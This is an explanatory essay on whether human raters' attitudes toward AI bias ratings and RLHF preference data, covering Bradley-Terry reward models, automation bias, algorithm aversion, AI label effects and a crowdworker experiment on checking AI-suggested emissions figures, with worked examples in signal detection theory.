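# Do raters' attitudes toward AI distort human evaluations of AI behaviour?

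## How people rate AI systems, and what an attitude toward AI is

In human evaluation of AI, people judge what AI systems produce. Companies and researchers use these judgments to compare systems, catch mistakes and train new models. They need people because many qualities, such as the clarity of an explanation or the charm of a poem, can't be tested automatically. These people are called raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers), and they already have views about AI when they start. Some are enthusiastic, some are wary, and some think AI is ruining their profession. Here, an attitude toward AI means a person's general favourable or unfavourable evaluation of AI, held before seeing the item to be rated. If such attitudes shift the ratings, a comparison of two systems may partly reflect the raters' attitudes, and a model trained on the ratings may learn those attitudes along with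 the raters' judgment of quality.

### Three rating jobs

The simplest rating task is to score one output on its own. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from human judgments, describes the usual 1-to-5 scale and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply, which collect the same kind of judgment with only two options.

More often, raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer, sometimes on a 5-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an 8-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Developers mostly train on comparisons and keep single scores as supplementary information. One advantage of comparisons is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The judgment is only relative, so when both answers are wrong, the rater still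 picks the less bad one. Paid professionals produce most of the data for the best-known models, but ordinary users also contribute when ChatGPT shows them two replies side by side or when they vote on the public comparison site Arena.

In the remaining job, the rater checks an AI's answer for errors and either accepts or corrects it. The answer might be a label on an image, a translated sentence or a summary of a contract. There is usually a correct answer, so researchers can count how often raters accept a wrong one (undercorrection) or reject a right one (overcorrection). An effect of attitude is much easier to spot in these counts than in a choice between two poems.

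### From one choice to a trained model

In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, a prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and says that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The rater clicks on A. She may also indicate how strongly she prefers it, but developers usually discard that and store only the prompt, A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one. Meta did use the strength of preference when training Llama 2, requiring a wider gap between the two answers' scores when raters felt strongly, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank. A large collection of such records is called preference data.

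To get from choices to scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and supposes that A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as p = exp(r), so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative, and dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A), gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

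When the scores are equal, the probability is one half. It rises to about 73% if A leads by 1 point and about 88% if A leads by 2. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It worked in early systems and remained in use.

The scores come from a reward model, typically a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. For each stored pair, the training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. Suppose the rater chose A. If the reward model scores A and B equally, the penalty is 0.69. If it scores A higher by 2, the penalty falls to 0.13, and if it scores B higher by 2, the penalty rises to 2.13. Training therefore adjusts the model's settings most for the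 pairs it gets wrong. After training on enough pairs, the model can score answers that no rater has seen.

The developer then has the chat model answer new prompts, scores the answers with the reward model, and adjusts the chat model to give answers that score higher, with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. The one click on response A has made the chat model very slightly more likely to name a mechanism and less likely to write "and stuff".

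The reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, with no information about the rater. Random errors by individual raters make the scores noisier, but if many raters lean the same way for the same reason, that lean becomes part of r. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that r reflects the annotators' psychology and culture, and even the interface they used, as well as the helpfulness and honesty that developers wanted to capture. Outsiders can seldom check for these influences. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

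### Attitude, trust, belief and reliance

Researchers who study how people regard AI measure several different things and often call them all "trust". A general attitude is an overall evaluation of AI as a class of technology. Trust is narrower because it concerns a particular agent and a particular goal. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. A capability belief is a view, true or false, about what a given system can and cannot do. Reliance is the behaviour of using a system's output or acting on it.

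Lee and See borrow a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may judge that using it isn't worth the effort.

Suppose a rater named Dana used to translate for a living. Her general attitude toward AI is dislike, because she blames it for the collapse of her rates. She believes, correctly, that current systems translate technical German well. She also believes that they can't keep terminology consistent over a long document, which is false of the system she is rating. She trusts this system with instruction manuals, which it has always handled well for her, but wouldn't trust it with a contract. On a Friday afternoon, with forty pages of a manual left to check, she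 approves thirty-eight without opening the German. Dana would count as a sceptic in a survey asking whether AI is good for society, but her click log would make her look like one of the most trusting people on the project. If she marks a page down for inconsistent terminology without looking, the cause is a false belief, which a demonstration might correct without changing her dislike of AI.

Dana is invented, but real people show similar gaps between what they say about an AI and what they do, at least in studies of advice-taking, where a person makes a decision with an AI's recommendation in view. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received feedback on an unhelpful assistant's advice and rated its reliability at 2.5 on a 7-point scale, then followed it on 61% of the final trials. Trust and reliance are usually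 linked, but loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated readiness to rely on an AI system and their tendency to follow its advice, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants in that study who were less ready to rely on the system made more use of the underlying evidence, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that attitudes may affect how much people check.

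People's use of AI doesn't always match how credible they find it. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) considered their human teaching assistants more credible than AI but turned to AI more, because asking it had fewer social drawbacks. These interviews show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is.

Earlier studies cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that a person's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI assistance. Propensity to trust differs from liking AI, so these studies don't establish whether attitudes toward AI predict reliance. They do suggest that it is risky to assume a broad disposition will predict particular decisions.

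Reliance is also hard to observe. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people may agree with an AI's suggestion simply because they would have reached the same answer unaided. If Dana would have produced the same translation herself, her approval does not show that she relied on the AI. One remedy, used in *Adjust for Trust*, is to record the person's own answer first and then count how often they switch to the AI's answer when the two disagree.

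### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Three older terms turn up constantly in this literature, and all of them predate the current generation of chatbots.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. The early experiments on it came from aviation research. For *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students do a simulated flying task. Half of them had a computerised monitor that prompted them to respond to events. These students knew that the monitor could err and that their gauges were always right, yet they followed the monitor an average of 3.92 of the six times it contradicted the other instruments. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the monitor failed to flag, compared with 0.18 for students without a monitor.

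The students followed the monitor too often even though they underestimated its accuracy, on average putting it at about 82% when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in it can't be the whole explanation. They still did better with the monitor than without it over the whole session, because it was usually right. Divided attention probably contributed to the over-reliance. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, found that complacency sets in when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, a condition familiar to raters with long queues.

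Algorithm aversion is preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's without good grounds. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people forecast outcomes such as the success of business-school students, then stake a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model forecast, and so make mistakes, were less likely to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. Seeing the model's errors reliably lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing a human's larger errors mostly didn't lower their confidence in the human.

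Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave the opposite tendency its name in *Algorithm appreciation*. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed everyone the same advice (163 pounds), and let them revise their guesses. On average, people moved 45% of the way toward the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it was the average guess of other participants.

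These results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues observe that Dietvorst's participants also favoured the model or were indifferent until they saw it fail. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a later synthesis of 163 studies with over 82,000 reactions. The synthesis concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a person.

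Neither founding experiment is good evidence that people who dislike AI rate it lower. Both varied what participants saw or were told and did not try to change their general attitudes, and the "algorithm" in the weight-guessing study was just an average of earlier guesses. Perceived capability, a large part of the 2025 synthesis's explanation, is a belief about a system, and it may be well founded. Logg's participants who moved further toward the algorithm's advice generally ended up closer to the true weight of 164 pounds, so relying on it wasn't a mistake.

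### How an attitude could reach a rating

There are four plausible routes from a rater's attitude to the number or choice that gets recorded.

An attitude toward AI might affect ratings through general leniency, a rater's tendency to score everything high or low. An enthusiast gives a 4 to outputs that a sceptic would give a 3. This matters a good deal when different raters score different systems on a 1-to-5 scale. It should matter much less when a rater chooses between two AI answers, because adding the same bonus to both leaves the difference r_A - r_B unchanged.

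Attitudes might also change how much checking a rater does. Someone who admires AI may skim an answer, while someone who distrusts it may open the source. This most directly affects error checking, but it can also affect pairwise choices. The effect doesn't cancel out between the two answers, because careless reading helps a fluent answer with an invented fact but not a plain, correct one.

An AI label effect is a change in ratings of identical content that occurs because raters have been told it comes from AI. A rater's attitude toward AI could make that change larger or smaller. This can affect comparisons between human and machine writing. It has little effect when both responses come from the model being trained and the rater knows it, because the label then applies equally to both.

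The last way a rater's attitude toward AI could affect a rating is through what an output says about AI. One answer to a question about jobs might predict that automation will make everyone richer, and the other that it will put millions out of work. Or one answer might open by warning that it comes from an AI and could be mistaken, while the other just answers the question. In both cases the answers differ on something the rater has feelings about, so those feelings could affect even a strict pairwise comparison between two unlabelled answers.

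## When an effect of attitude counts as a distortion

A rater's attitude toward AI has an effect if the same rater, given the same output and instructions, would have given a different rating had she liked AI more or less. The effect is a distortion only if it moves the rating away from what the project set out to measure. Experiments can show whether an effect exists, but somebody has to decide what the ratings are supposed to measure. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical paper on training from human feedback, developers rarely make that decision explicit. Whether an effect counts as a distortion also depends on whether the ratings concern questions with a right answer, identical content under different labels, or questions on which people want different things from AI.

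### Questions with a right answer

Suppose Dana, the former translator, is checking a manual in which the AI has changed a tightening torque of 25 newton-metres to 52. A colleague who loves AI approves the page. Dana, who resents AI, rejects the next page, which is correct. Both are wrong, and neither can defend the verdict as a matter of taste. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a paper on annotation in political science, classifies such disagreements as differences in competence. The usual remedy is to give accurate raters more weight and settle on a single answer. A rater's attitude can also make them more or less accurate.

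A rater's attitude toward AI can make ratings more or less accurate. If distrust makes Dana open the German text and catch the 52, her attitude has improved the rating. That isn't a distortion, because the standard is accuracy, not neutrality toward AI. But an auditor needs to count both the bad pages a rater accepts and the good pages a rater rejects. In a batch of 100 pages with ten bad ones, a rater who rejects everything catches all ten but also rejects 90 good pages.

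### Identical content under different labels

Experiments on the AI label effect vary only the stated author of a text. If the researchers assign the labels at random, a consistent gap in the ratings must come from the label. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies. They rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when the replies were labelled as human-written. Although the wording did not depend on the label, the whole gap may not be bias.

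However, one can argue that a rational reader should care who is speaking. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) discusses a model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one is no better than a coin toss. Suppose a reader thinks a claim about cough remedies is as likely to be true as false, and then hears it from a nurse she considers 90% likely to be reliable. The nurse would make the claim with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false, so the reader should now be 95% confident in it. If she heard the same sentence from a source she considered only 50% likely to be reliable, those probabilities would be 0.75 and 0.25, and she should be 75% confident.

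A claim can also change how much a reader trusts its source. Collins and colleagues used, for example, the claim that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. If the reader had given this claim a 10% chance of being true beforehand, hearing it from the nurse should lower the reader's confidence in the nurse from 90% to about 64%. In the experiments, people did use the source to judge the claim and the claim to judge the source.

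The same reasoning can justify a rater's response to an AI label. A lawyer scoring a legal summary may have no time to look up the cases it cites. If she knows that chatbots sometimes invent cases, she has good reason to rate the summary as less dependable when it is labelled as a chatbot's work.

This defence covers only what the rater can't check for herself. Once she has looked up the cases, she learns nothing more from the label about whether they exist. The defence also requires her discount to match the system's record. If the system invents 2% of its citations and she supposes that it invents half, she is acting on a false belief about its capability. And if two raters know the same things about the system and differ only in how they feel about AI, it is hard to defend a difference between their discounts as inference.

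Some rating questions are about where the work came from. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, the label effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. "I feel this with you" is partly a report about the writer, so a reader who doubts that a language model feels anything has a reason to value it less, though not to call it less grammatical. Participants in an art study described by Columbia Business School made a similar distinction. They judged AI-made pictures to show as much skill as human-made ones, but rated them lower on creativity, labour and monetary value. Labour is a fact about how a picture was made, and a picture's origin has long affected what buyers will pay. Creativity is a less clear case, because it may describe the picture or the process.

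Readers also want to know whether a writer used AI. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) used hypothetical reading and writing situations and found that readers were more likely than writers to think a writer should disclose AI use. This makes it harder to dismiss readers' interest in a text's origin as an artifact of laboratory experiments, though it doesn't show that they would be right to score AI-assisted text lower.

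Suppose a developer collecting training data asks raters to compare sample answers, labelled as human-written or AI-written, to decide which style a chatbot should learn. All the chatbot's replies will be AI-written whichever style it learns, so a penalty for AI authorship can't help the developer choose. The labels' effect on ratings is therefore a distortion, even if each rater's dislike of machine authorship is reasonable.

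### Raters who want different things

Many questions about how an AI should behave have no established right answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed descriptions by 1,500 people in 75 countries of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, while most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of respondents. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, including sourced claims, expert opinion and unpopular views. Respondents also disagreed about whether an AI should be human-like and whether it should have guardrails, the restrictions on what it will do. The respondents were all English-speaking crowdworkers, their answers averaged 40 words, and two people sorting the answers into categories agreed only moderately. Still, it would be strange to call either side of the disagreement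 about human-likeness mistaken.

A rater's attitude toward AI could well influence such wishes. Someone who dislikes AI may want a chatbot that stays impersonal and regularly mentions that it is a machine, while an enthusiast may want a witty companion. An auditor who removed all effects of attitude from their ratings would also remove some information about what they want.

Researchers have grown more sympathetic to disagreement of this kind. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts that people who built labelled datasets traditionally assumed each item had one correct label and treated dissent as noise. Later work found that on some tasks raters still disagree however many ratings researchers collect. This led to a position called perspectivism. Weak perspectivists acknowledge that raters differ, and may weight them unequally, but still produce one label per item. Strong perspectivists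 keep all the answers and model which raters gave which answers.

But disagreement doesn't prove that both sides have a legitimate view. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) notes that annotators also differ because some of them misread the item, and describes a proposal to have them explain their labels so that researchers can separate errors from real differences of view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some of the answers raters give may not express a preference at all. For attitudes toward AI, a useful check is whether the rater would keep the preference after learning the correct facts. Dana might not keep her preference for the answer that opens with a warning if it rests on her mistaken belief about terminology, but she would if she prefers that answer because she thinks machines should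 announce themselves.

The same liking can also be a fair preference on one question and an error on another. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people interacted with assistants prompted to express particular opinions. People preferred the assistants that agreed with them, which is a fair answer to a question about which assistant they enjoy talking to. They also judged those assistants more competent. If a rating form asks which assistant is better at arithmetic, agreement about politics shouldn't affect the answer. The study concerned opinions on other subjects rather than attitudes toward AI, but the same problem arises whenever one person answers both kinds of question.

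### A model of a rating

To see which effects of attitude survive in a comparison, it helps to write a rating as a sum:

rating = item quality + rater leniency + b × attitude + g × attitude × feature + noise

Item quality is the score the output deserves on whatever the project is trying to measure. Attitude might run from -1 for a sceptic to +1 for an enthusiast. Feature is 1 if the output has a particular property, such as a confident tone or an AI label, and 0 if it doesn't. A one-point rise in attitude adds b to the rating of every output, and a further g if the output has the feature. This literature calls the effect that g measures an attitude-by-feature interaction.

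Two experiments on relationship advice found an effect that looks like b. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people and then another 500 used 5-point scales to rate advice written by humans or by GPT-4. People with more positive attitudes toward AI gave higher ratings overall, both for quality and for three kinds of empathy. The effect was modest. Participants answered the attitude questions after rating the texts, so the texts may have affected their answers. The researchers estimated one attitude effect across all the texts and did not test whether AI enthusiasts were especially generous to advice with an AI label, which would be an example of g.

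Now let one rater judge two outputs, A and B. Her impressions of them are

A: quality of A + leniency + b × attitude + g × attitude × (feature of A) + noise

B: quality of B + leniency + b × attitude + g × attitude × (feature of B) + noise

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves

A - B: (quality of A - quality of B) + g × attitude × (feature of A - feature of B) + (difference in noise)

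Her leniency and the b × attitude term cancel out because both are the same for the two outputs. The g term cancels out only if both outputs have the feature or both lack it.

Examiners have relied on this cancellation for decades. Bramley (2007) gives the derivation for judges' severity in *Paired Comparison Methods*, a chapter on comparing British exam boards, and credits it to a 1978 paper by Andrich. An examiner who thinks all of this year's scripts are dreadful can still judge which of two is better. Bramley also discusses a bias that would not cancel, since examiners may favour scripts from their own board. Most of the studies avoided this by never giving examiners their own board's scripts. The alternative was to let them judge those scripts and then check whether their unexpected judgements mostly involved them. A preference for AI-labelled answers would not cancel either.

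The cancellation depends on one person seeing both outputs. If enthusiasts score one system and sceptics score an equally good one, with b = 0.2 and attitudes of +1 and -1, the first system scores 0.4 points higher. The cancellation also doesn't fully work if the project derives comparisons from separate 1-to-5 scores, because a generous rater may give both answers a 5 even if one is better.

Leniency alone can distort results on rating scales. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed scores that 15 trained raters in an OpenAI project had given to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI models. It used a model that estimates both each rater's severity and each summary's quality. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and adjusting for severity changed the ranking of the sources. Nobody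 measured these raters' attitudes toward AI, so their severity may have had nothing to do with attitude. But an estimate of each rater's overall severity would include b × attitude along with ordinary leniency, even if nobody could separate the two. It would not include g, because a rater with a feature-specific attitude effect is harsh on some outputs and easy on others.

### Eighty enthusiasts and twenty sceptics

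An invented example shows how much damage g can do. Answer B is slightly better than answer A, so the true quality difference, A minus B, is -0.1. A has a feature that enthusiasts like and sceptics dislike, such as an upbeat remark about AI, and B lacks it. Let g be 0.3 and let every rater have an attitude of either +1 or -1. For an enthusiast, A's apparent lead is -0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2. For a sceptic it is -0.1 - 0.3 = -0.4. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these leads into probabilities of choosing A:

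| Who chooses | Calculation | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| An enthusiast | 1/(1+exp(-0.2)) | 0.550 |
| A sceptic | 1/(1+exp(0.4)) | 0.401 |
| A pool with 80% enthusiasts | 0.8 × 0.550 + 0.2 × 0.401 | 0.520 |
| A balanced pool | 0.5 × 0.550 + 0.5 × 0.401 | 0.476 |

The pool with 80% enthusiasts prefers A, the worse answer, and the balanced pool prefers B. Raters with no feelings about AI would choose A with probability 0.475, so the balanced pool comes very close to the right figure even though nobody in it is neutral. The pool's preference changes from B to A when enthusiasts make up about two thirds of it.

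Hiring more raters from the same pool doesn't remove the distortion. Averaging many raters' impressions shrinks the noise toward zero, but leaves the true difference plus g times the pool's average attitude. In the 80/20 pool the average attitude is 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6, so the shift is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which turns a true difference of -0.1 into +0.08 and wrongly puts A ahead. If each rater votes once, a larger panel is more likely to reach this wrong result. A panel of 101 backs A about 66% of the time, and a panel of 10,001 does so more than 99.9% of the time.

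A reward model trained on these choices would learn that A leads by about 0.08. Without data on the raters, it can only link that lead to something in the text, most likely the upbeat remark. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model "hidden context". They proved that, even with unlimited data, the standard method ranks answers by their average probability of beating the alternatives across the mix of raters who supplied the data. With only two answers, the one chosen more often across the pool ranks higher.

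Their proof also applies when every rater's preference is legitimate. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from users, perhaps 80% of whom come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. In an invented case where 80 students each gain 1 point of benefit from a shorter answer and 20 each lose 10, the chatbot would learn to give the shorter answer even though it lowers the total benefit by 120 points. This can happen without any rater being biased or mistaken, because the method records which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them.

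### What raters are for

Whether the 0.520 in the example is an error depends on the raters' role. People who work on preference data disagree about this role, often without noticing. Coyne distinguishes several roles and argues that each calls for a different way of choosing raters, checking their work and combining their answers.

When raters judge a matter of fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, any shift away from the truth is a distortion, however many raters share it. Developers who combine such judgments by majority vote are relying on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that if independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority vote of a large group is almost certainly right. The opposite holds if each voter is more likely to be wrong. In the 80/20 pool, if B is in fact correct, the typical vote is slightly more likely to be wrong, so adding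 raters makes the majority less reliable. Agreement between raters, a common check on quality, offers little protection against an attitude that most of them share.

Raters may instead be a sample of the public, used to show what people want or find offensive. An individual's attitude is then part of the data, and distortion comes from any mismatch between the pool and the target population. If people may legitimately like or dislike upbeat remarks about AI, and 80% of the public is enthusiastic, then 0.520 is the right answer and the balanced pool is the distorted one. If the public is evenly split, the project has recruited too many enthusiasts. Giving the sceptics' votes more weight could compensate, if someone has identified the sceptics. Coyne adds that for this purpose developers should keep the percentages as well as the winner, and shouldn't drop raters for disagreeing with one another.

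On a more ambitious view, raters have authority like that of a small legislature, and developers should follow their decision because of whom they represent, even if nobody can show that it is correct. Disliking AI does not disqualify a rater, just as disliking taxes does not disqualify a voter. Only the procedure can go wrong, for example if people who like AI are more likely to sign up or if the company removes awkward members. Coyne concedes that a lone rater has no such authority. It requires a random or representative group, and probably a developer that has agreed to be bound by the group's decision.

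One objection is that the company still writes the questions and counts the votes. Coyne replies that organisations can hand over real power, as governments do when they create independent agencies. That seems right in principle, but it's convincing only if the company sometimes accepts a result it dislikes. Another problem with voting is that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the trained model, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed. A determined sceptic might therefore vote against answers she thinks are good.

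Finally, raters may stand in for the developers, judging thousands of cases as the developers would if they had time. Coyne finds this view in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which the researchers wrote, "we are aligning to our preferences". The researchers screened candidate raters partly by how often the candidates agreed with them. On this view, the developers' judgment is the standard, including any attitude toward AI that shapes it. If the developers are enthusiastic about AI, a sceptic's honest vote against the upbeat answer is an error, but an enthusiast's vote for it is not.

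If raters stand in for the company, the company remains clearly responsible for what its model does, and it arguably has a right to choose its product's tone. But a few developers then make decisions that affect millions of people. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that current methods combine conflicting wishes into a single reward model. Coyne proposes splitting the rating task, treating raters as witnesses on factual accuracy, as a sample of the community on offensiveness, as representatives on whether a model should take political stances, and mostly as stand-ins for the company on style. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each part counts.

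An auditor's job would be much easier if raters judged qualities such as accuracy and tone separately. Under the InstructGPT instructions, raters had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this leaves a rater unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own views. If AI enthusiasts and sceptics then differ in their overall preferences, nobody can tell how much of the gap is error. At least one group is making mistakes if they disagree about whether a dose is correct, but if they differ only on which tone they prefer, the ratings may accurately reflect their preferences.

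Mixing the roles can also create a distortion. Suppose a company says its raters represent the public but drops those who often disagree with its staff. If the staff are keen on AI, the dropped raters will tend to be sceptics, and an initially balanced pool will drift toward an 80/20 split in favour of enthusiasts.

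## How attitudes change the way people check AI output for errors

The most direct evidence that raters' attitudes matter comes from error checking, where researchers know the right answers. In the largest such study, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), 2,784 people checked figures that supposedly came from an AI. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures, so their advantage depends on how many of the figures are wrong.

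### Checking emissions figures

The participants were US crowdworkers recruited through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. First, 3,187 people answered six questions about AI and automation on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged each person's answers into an attitude score. A week later, they invited all of these people to what looked like an unrelated task. Only 1,230 took it, so the researchers filled the other places with people who had never seen the survey. Attitude scores therefore exist for fewer than half of the 2,784 people who did the task. Those 1,230 answered the survey before the task, so the task can't have influenced their answers.

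Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the participant marked as correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions such as those from business travel.) The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without using an AI, and planted errors of the kinds that language models had made on similar tables: numbers that were garbled, came from the wrong year or scope, or broke one of the rules shown on the screen. Experts had already established the correct values.

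The researchers also varied three things at random. Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to click. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 pay, if they finished in the most accurate tenth. Because the researchers had varied the first three suggestions, only the remaining seven tables counted toward the scores. Four of those had wrong suggestions and three had correct ones.

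Neither the bonus nor the early suggestions made a meaningful difference, but having to type a correction did. Participants who had to type corrections rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also kept more correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only clicked, though the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

In their 2025 preprint, Beck, Eckman and colleagues divided the surveyed participants into quarters by their attitude scores. The two quarters least favourable to AI rejected more suggestions than the two most favourable. They accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones, and they were more accurate overall.

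An earlier analysis of the same experiment, in Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), shows how large the differences were. It compares people below the median attitude score with people at or above it, adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and the experimental conditions. The regression takes as its baseline an Asian American woman under 35 who worked quickly, was offered no bonus and had no corrections to type. For someone like her, the coefficients work out as follows:

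| | Less favourable to AI | More favourable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures accepted (undercorrection) | 32% | 39% |
| Right figures rejected (overcorrection) | 37% | 35% |
| Accuracy over the seven tables | 65% | 63% |

The percentages would be different for other participants, but the differences would be in the same direction. Someone in the half more favourable to AI would miss roughly one more error for every fourteen wrong figures than someone in the other half. The evidence for that difference is fairly strong, since the coefficient is more than four times its standard error. The evidence on overcorrection is weaker, since that coefficient is only a little over twice its standard error.

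The 2026 article calls attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors, but the dissertation's coefficients don't support that ranking. The gaps in undercorrection between the fastest quarter of participants and everyone else, and between some ethnic groups, were about twice as large as the gap between the two halves of the attitude scale. Comparing the most and least favourable quarters might show a larger effect, but it seems safer to call attitudes a moderate predictor that few projects measure.

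The people who never took the survey were as accurate as the more favourable half of those who did. If they were a similar mix of enthusiasts and sceptics, their accuracy should have fallen between that of the two halves. Perhaps they liked AI more, or perhaps people who come back for a second job a week later are more careful than average. Beck and colleagues point out that an ordinary project, which surveys nobody in advance, would recruit people much like this group.

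### What the experiment can't settle

Beck and colleagues randomly assigned the typing, the early errors and the bonus, but not attitudes, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that make them better checkers. For example, someone with ten years in accounting might be both wary of AI and good at noticing that a number comes from the wrong column. The regression adjusts for demographics and time spent, so age or slower work alone doesn't explain sceptics' better checking, but it can't adjust for unrecorded experience.

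The study also had no group that read the tables without AI suggestions, a gap acknowledged in the preprint. Such a group would have helped to show whether sceptics read tables more accurately even without suggestions, in which case their advantage has little to do with how they treat AI. If they did better only with a suggestion on the screen, reliance on the suggestion would be the likelier cause.

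The study used a single ten-table task, and parts of it were too hard for the crowdworkers who did it. They caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules. One right figure, from a BlackBerry report, was marked correctly by only 21% of participants. Recognising it as right required knowing about two methods of accounting for purchased electricity. The scored tables included three right figures, so that one item strongly affects everyone's overcorrection rate.

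### Do sceptics see more errors, or just flag more?

Raters can catch more errors just by flagging more items, even if they can't read the table. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate skill at spotting errors from readiness to flag. In this theory, each item gives the rater an impression of how wrong it is. Wrong items look worse on average, but some correct items look worse than some wrong ones, and the rater flags everything that looks worse than some cut-off.

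The theory needs two figures for each rater. The hit rate H is the share of wrong items flagged, which is one minus undercorrection. The false-alarm rate F is the share of right items flagged, which is overcorrection. From these come a measure of discrimination, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), and a measure of where the cut-off lies, called the criterion, c:

d' = z(H) - z(F)

c = -(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d' of zero means the rater flags right and wrong items equally often, and a higher d' means she tells them apart better. A positive c means she is reluctant to flag items, and a negative c means she flags them readily.

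Suppose, hypothetically, that sceptics flag 70% of wrong items and 30% of right ones, while enthusiasts flag 55% and 18%. For the sceptics, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.30) is -0.52, so d' is 1.05 and c is 0. For the enthusiasts, z(0.55) is 0.13 and z(0.18) is -0.92, so d' is 1.04 and c is 0.39. The two groups are almost equally good at telling wrong items from right ones. The sceptics catch more errors only because they use a lower cut-off for flagging an item.

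Which group is more accurate then depends on how many of the items are wrong:

| | Sceptics | Enthusiasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong items flagged | 70% | 55% |
| Right items flagged | 30% | 18% |
| Accuracy when 4 of 7 items are wrong | 70% | 67% |
| Accuracy when 10% of items are wrong | 70% | 79% |

The sceptics score higher than the other group when four of seven items are wrong, as in the emissions experiment. If attitudes and the ability to spot errors stay the same but only one in ten items is wrong, the sceptics score nine points lower. The two groups score equally when 44% of the items are wrong. Many real checking jobs have an error rate far below that, because a system that was wrong nearly half the time would not be worth paying people to check.

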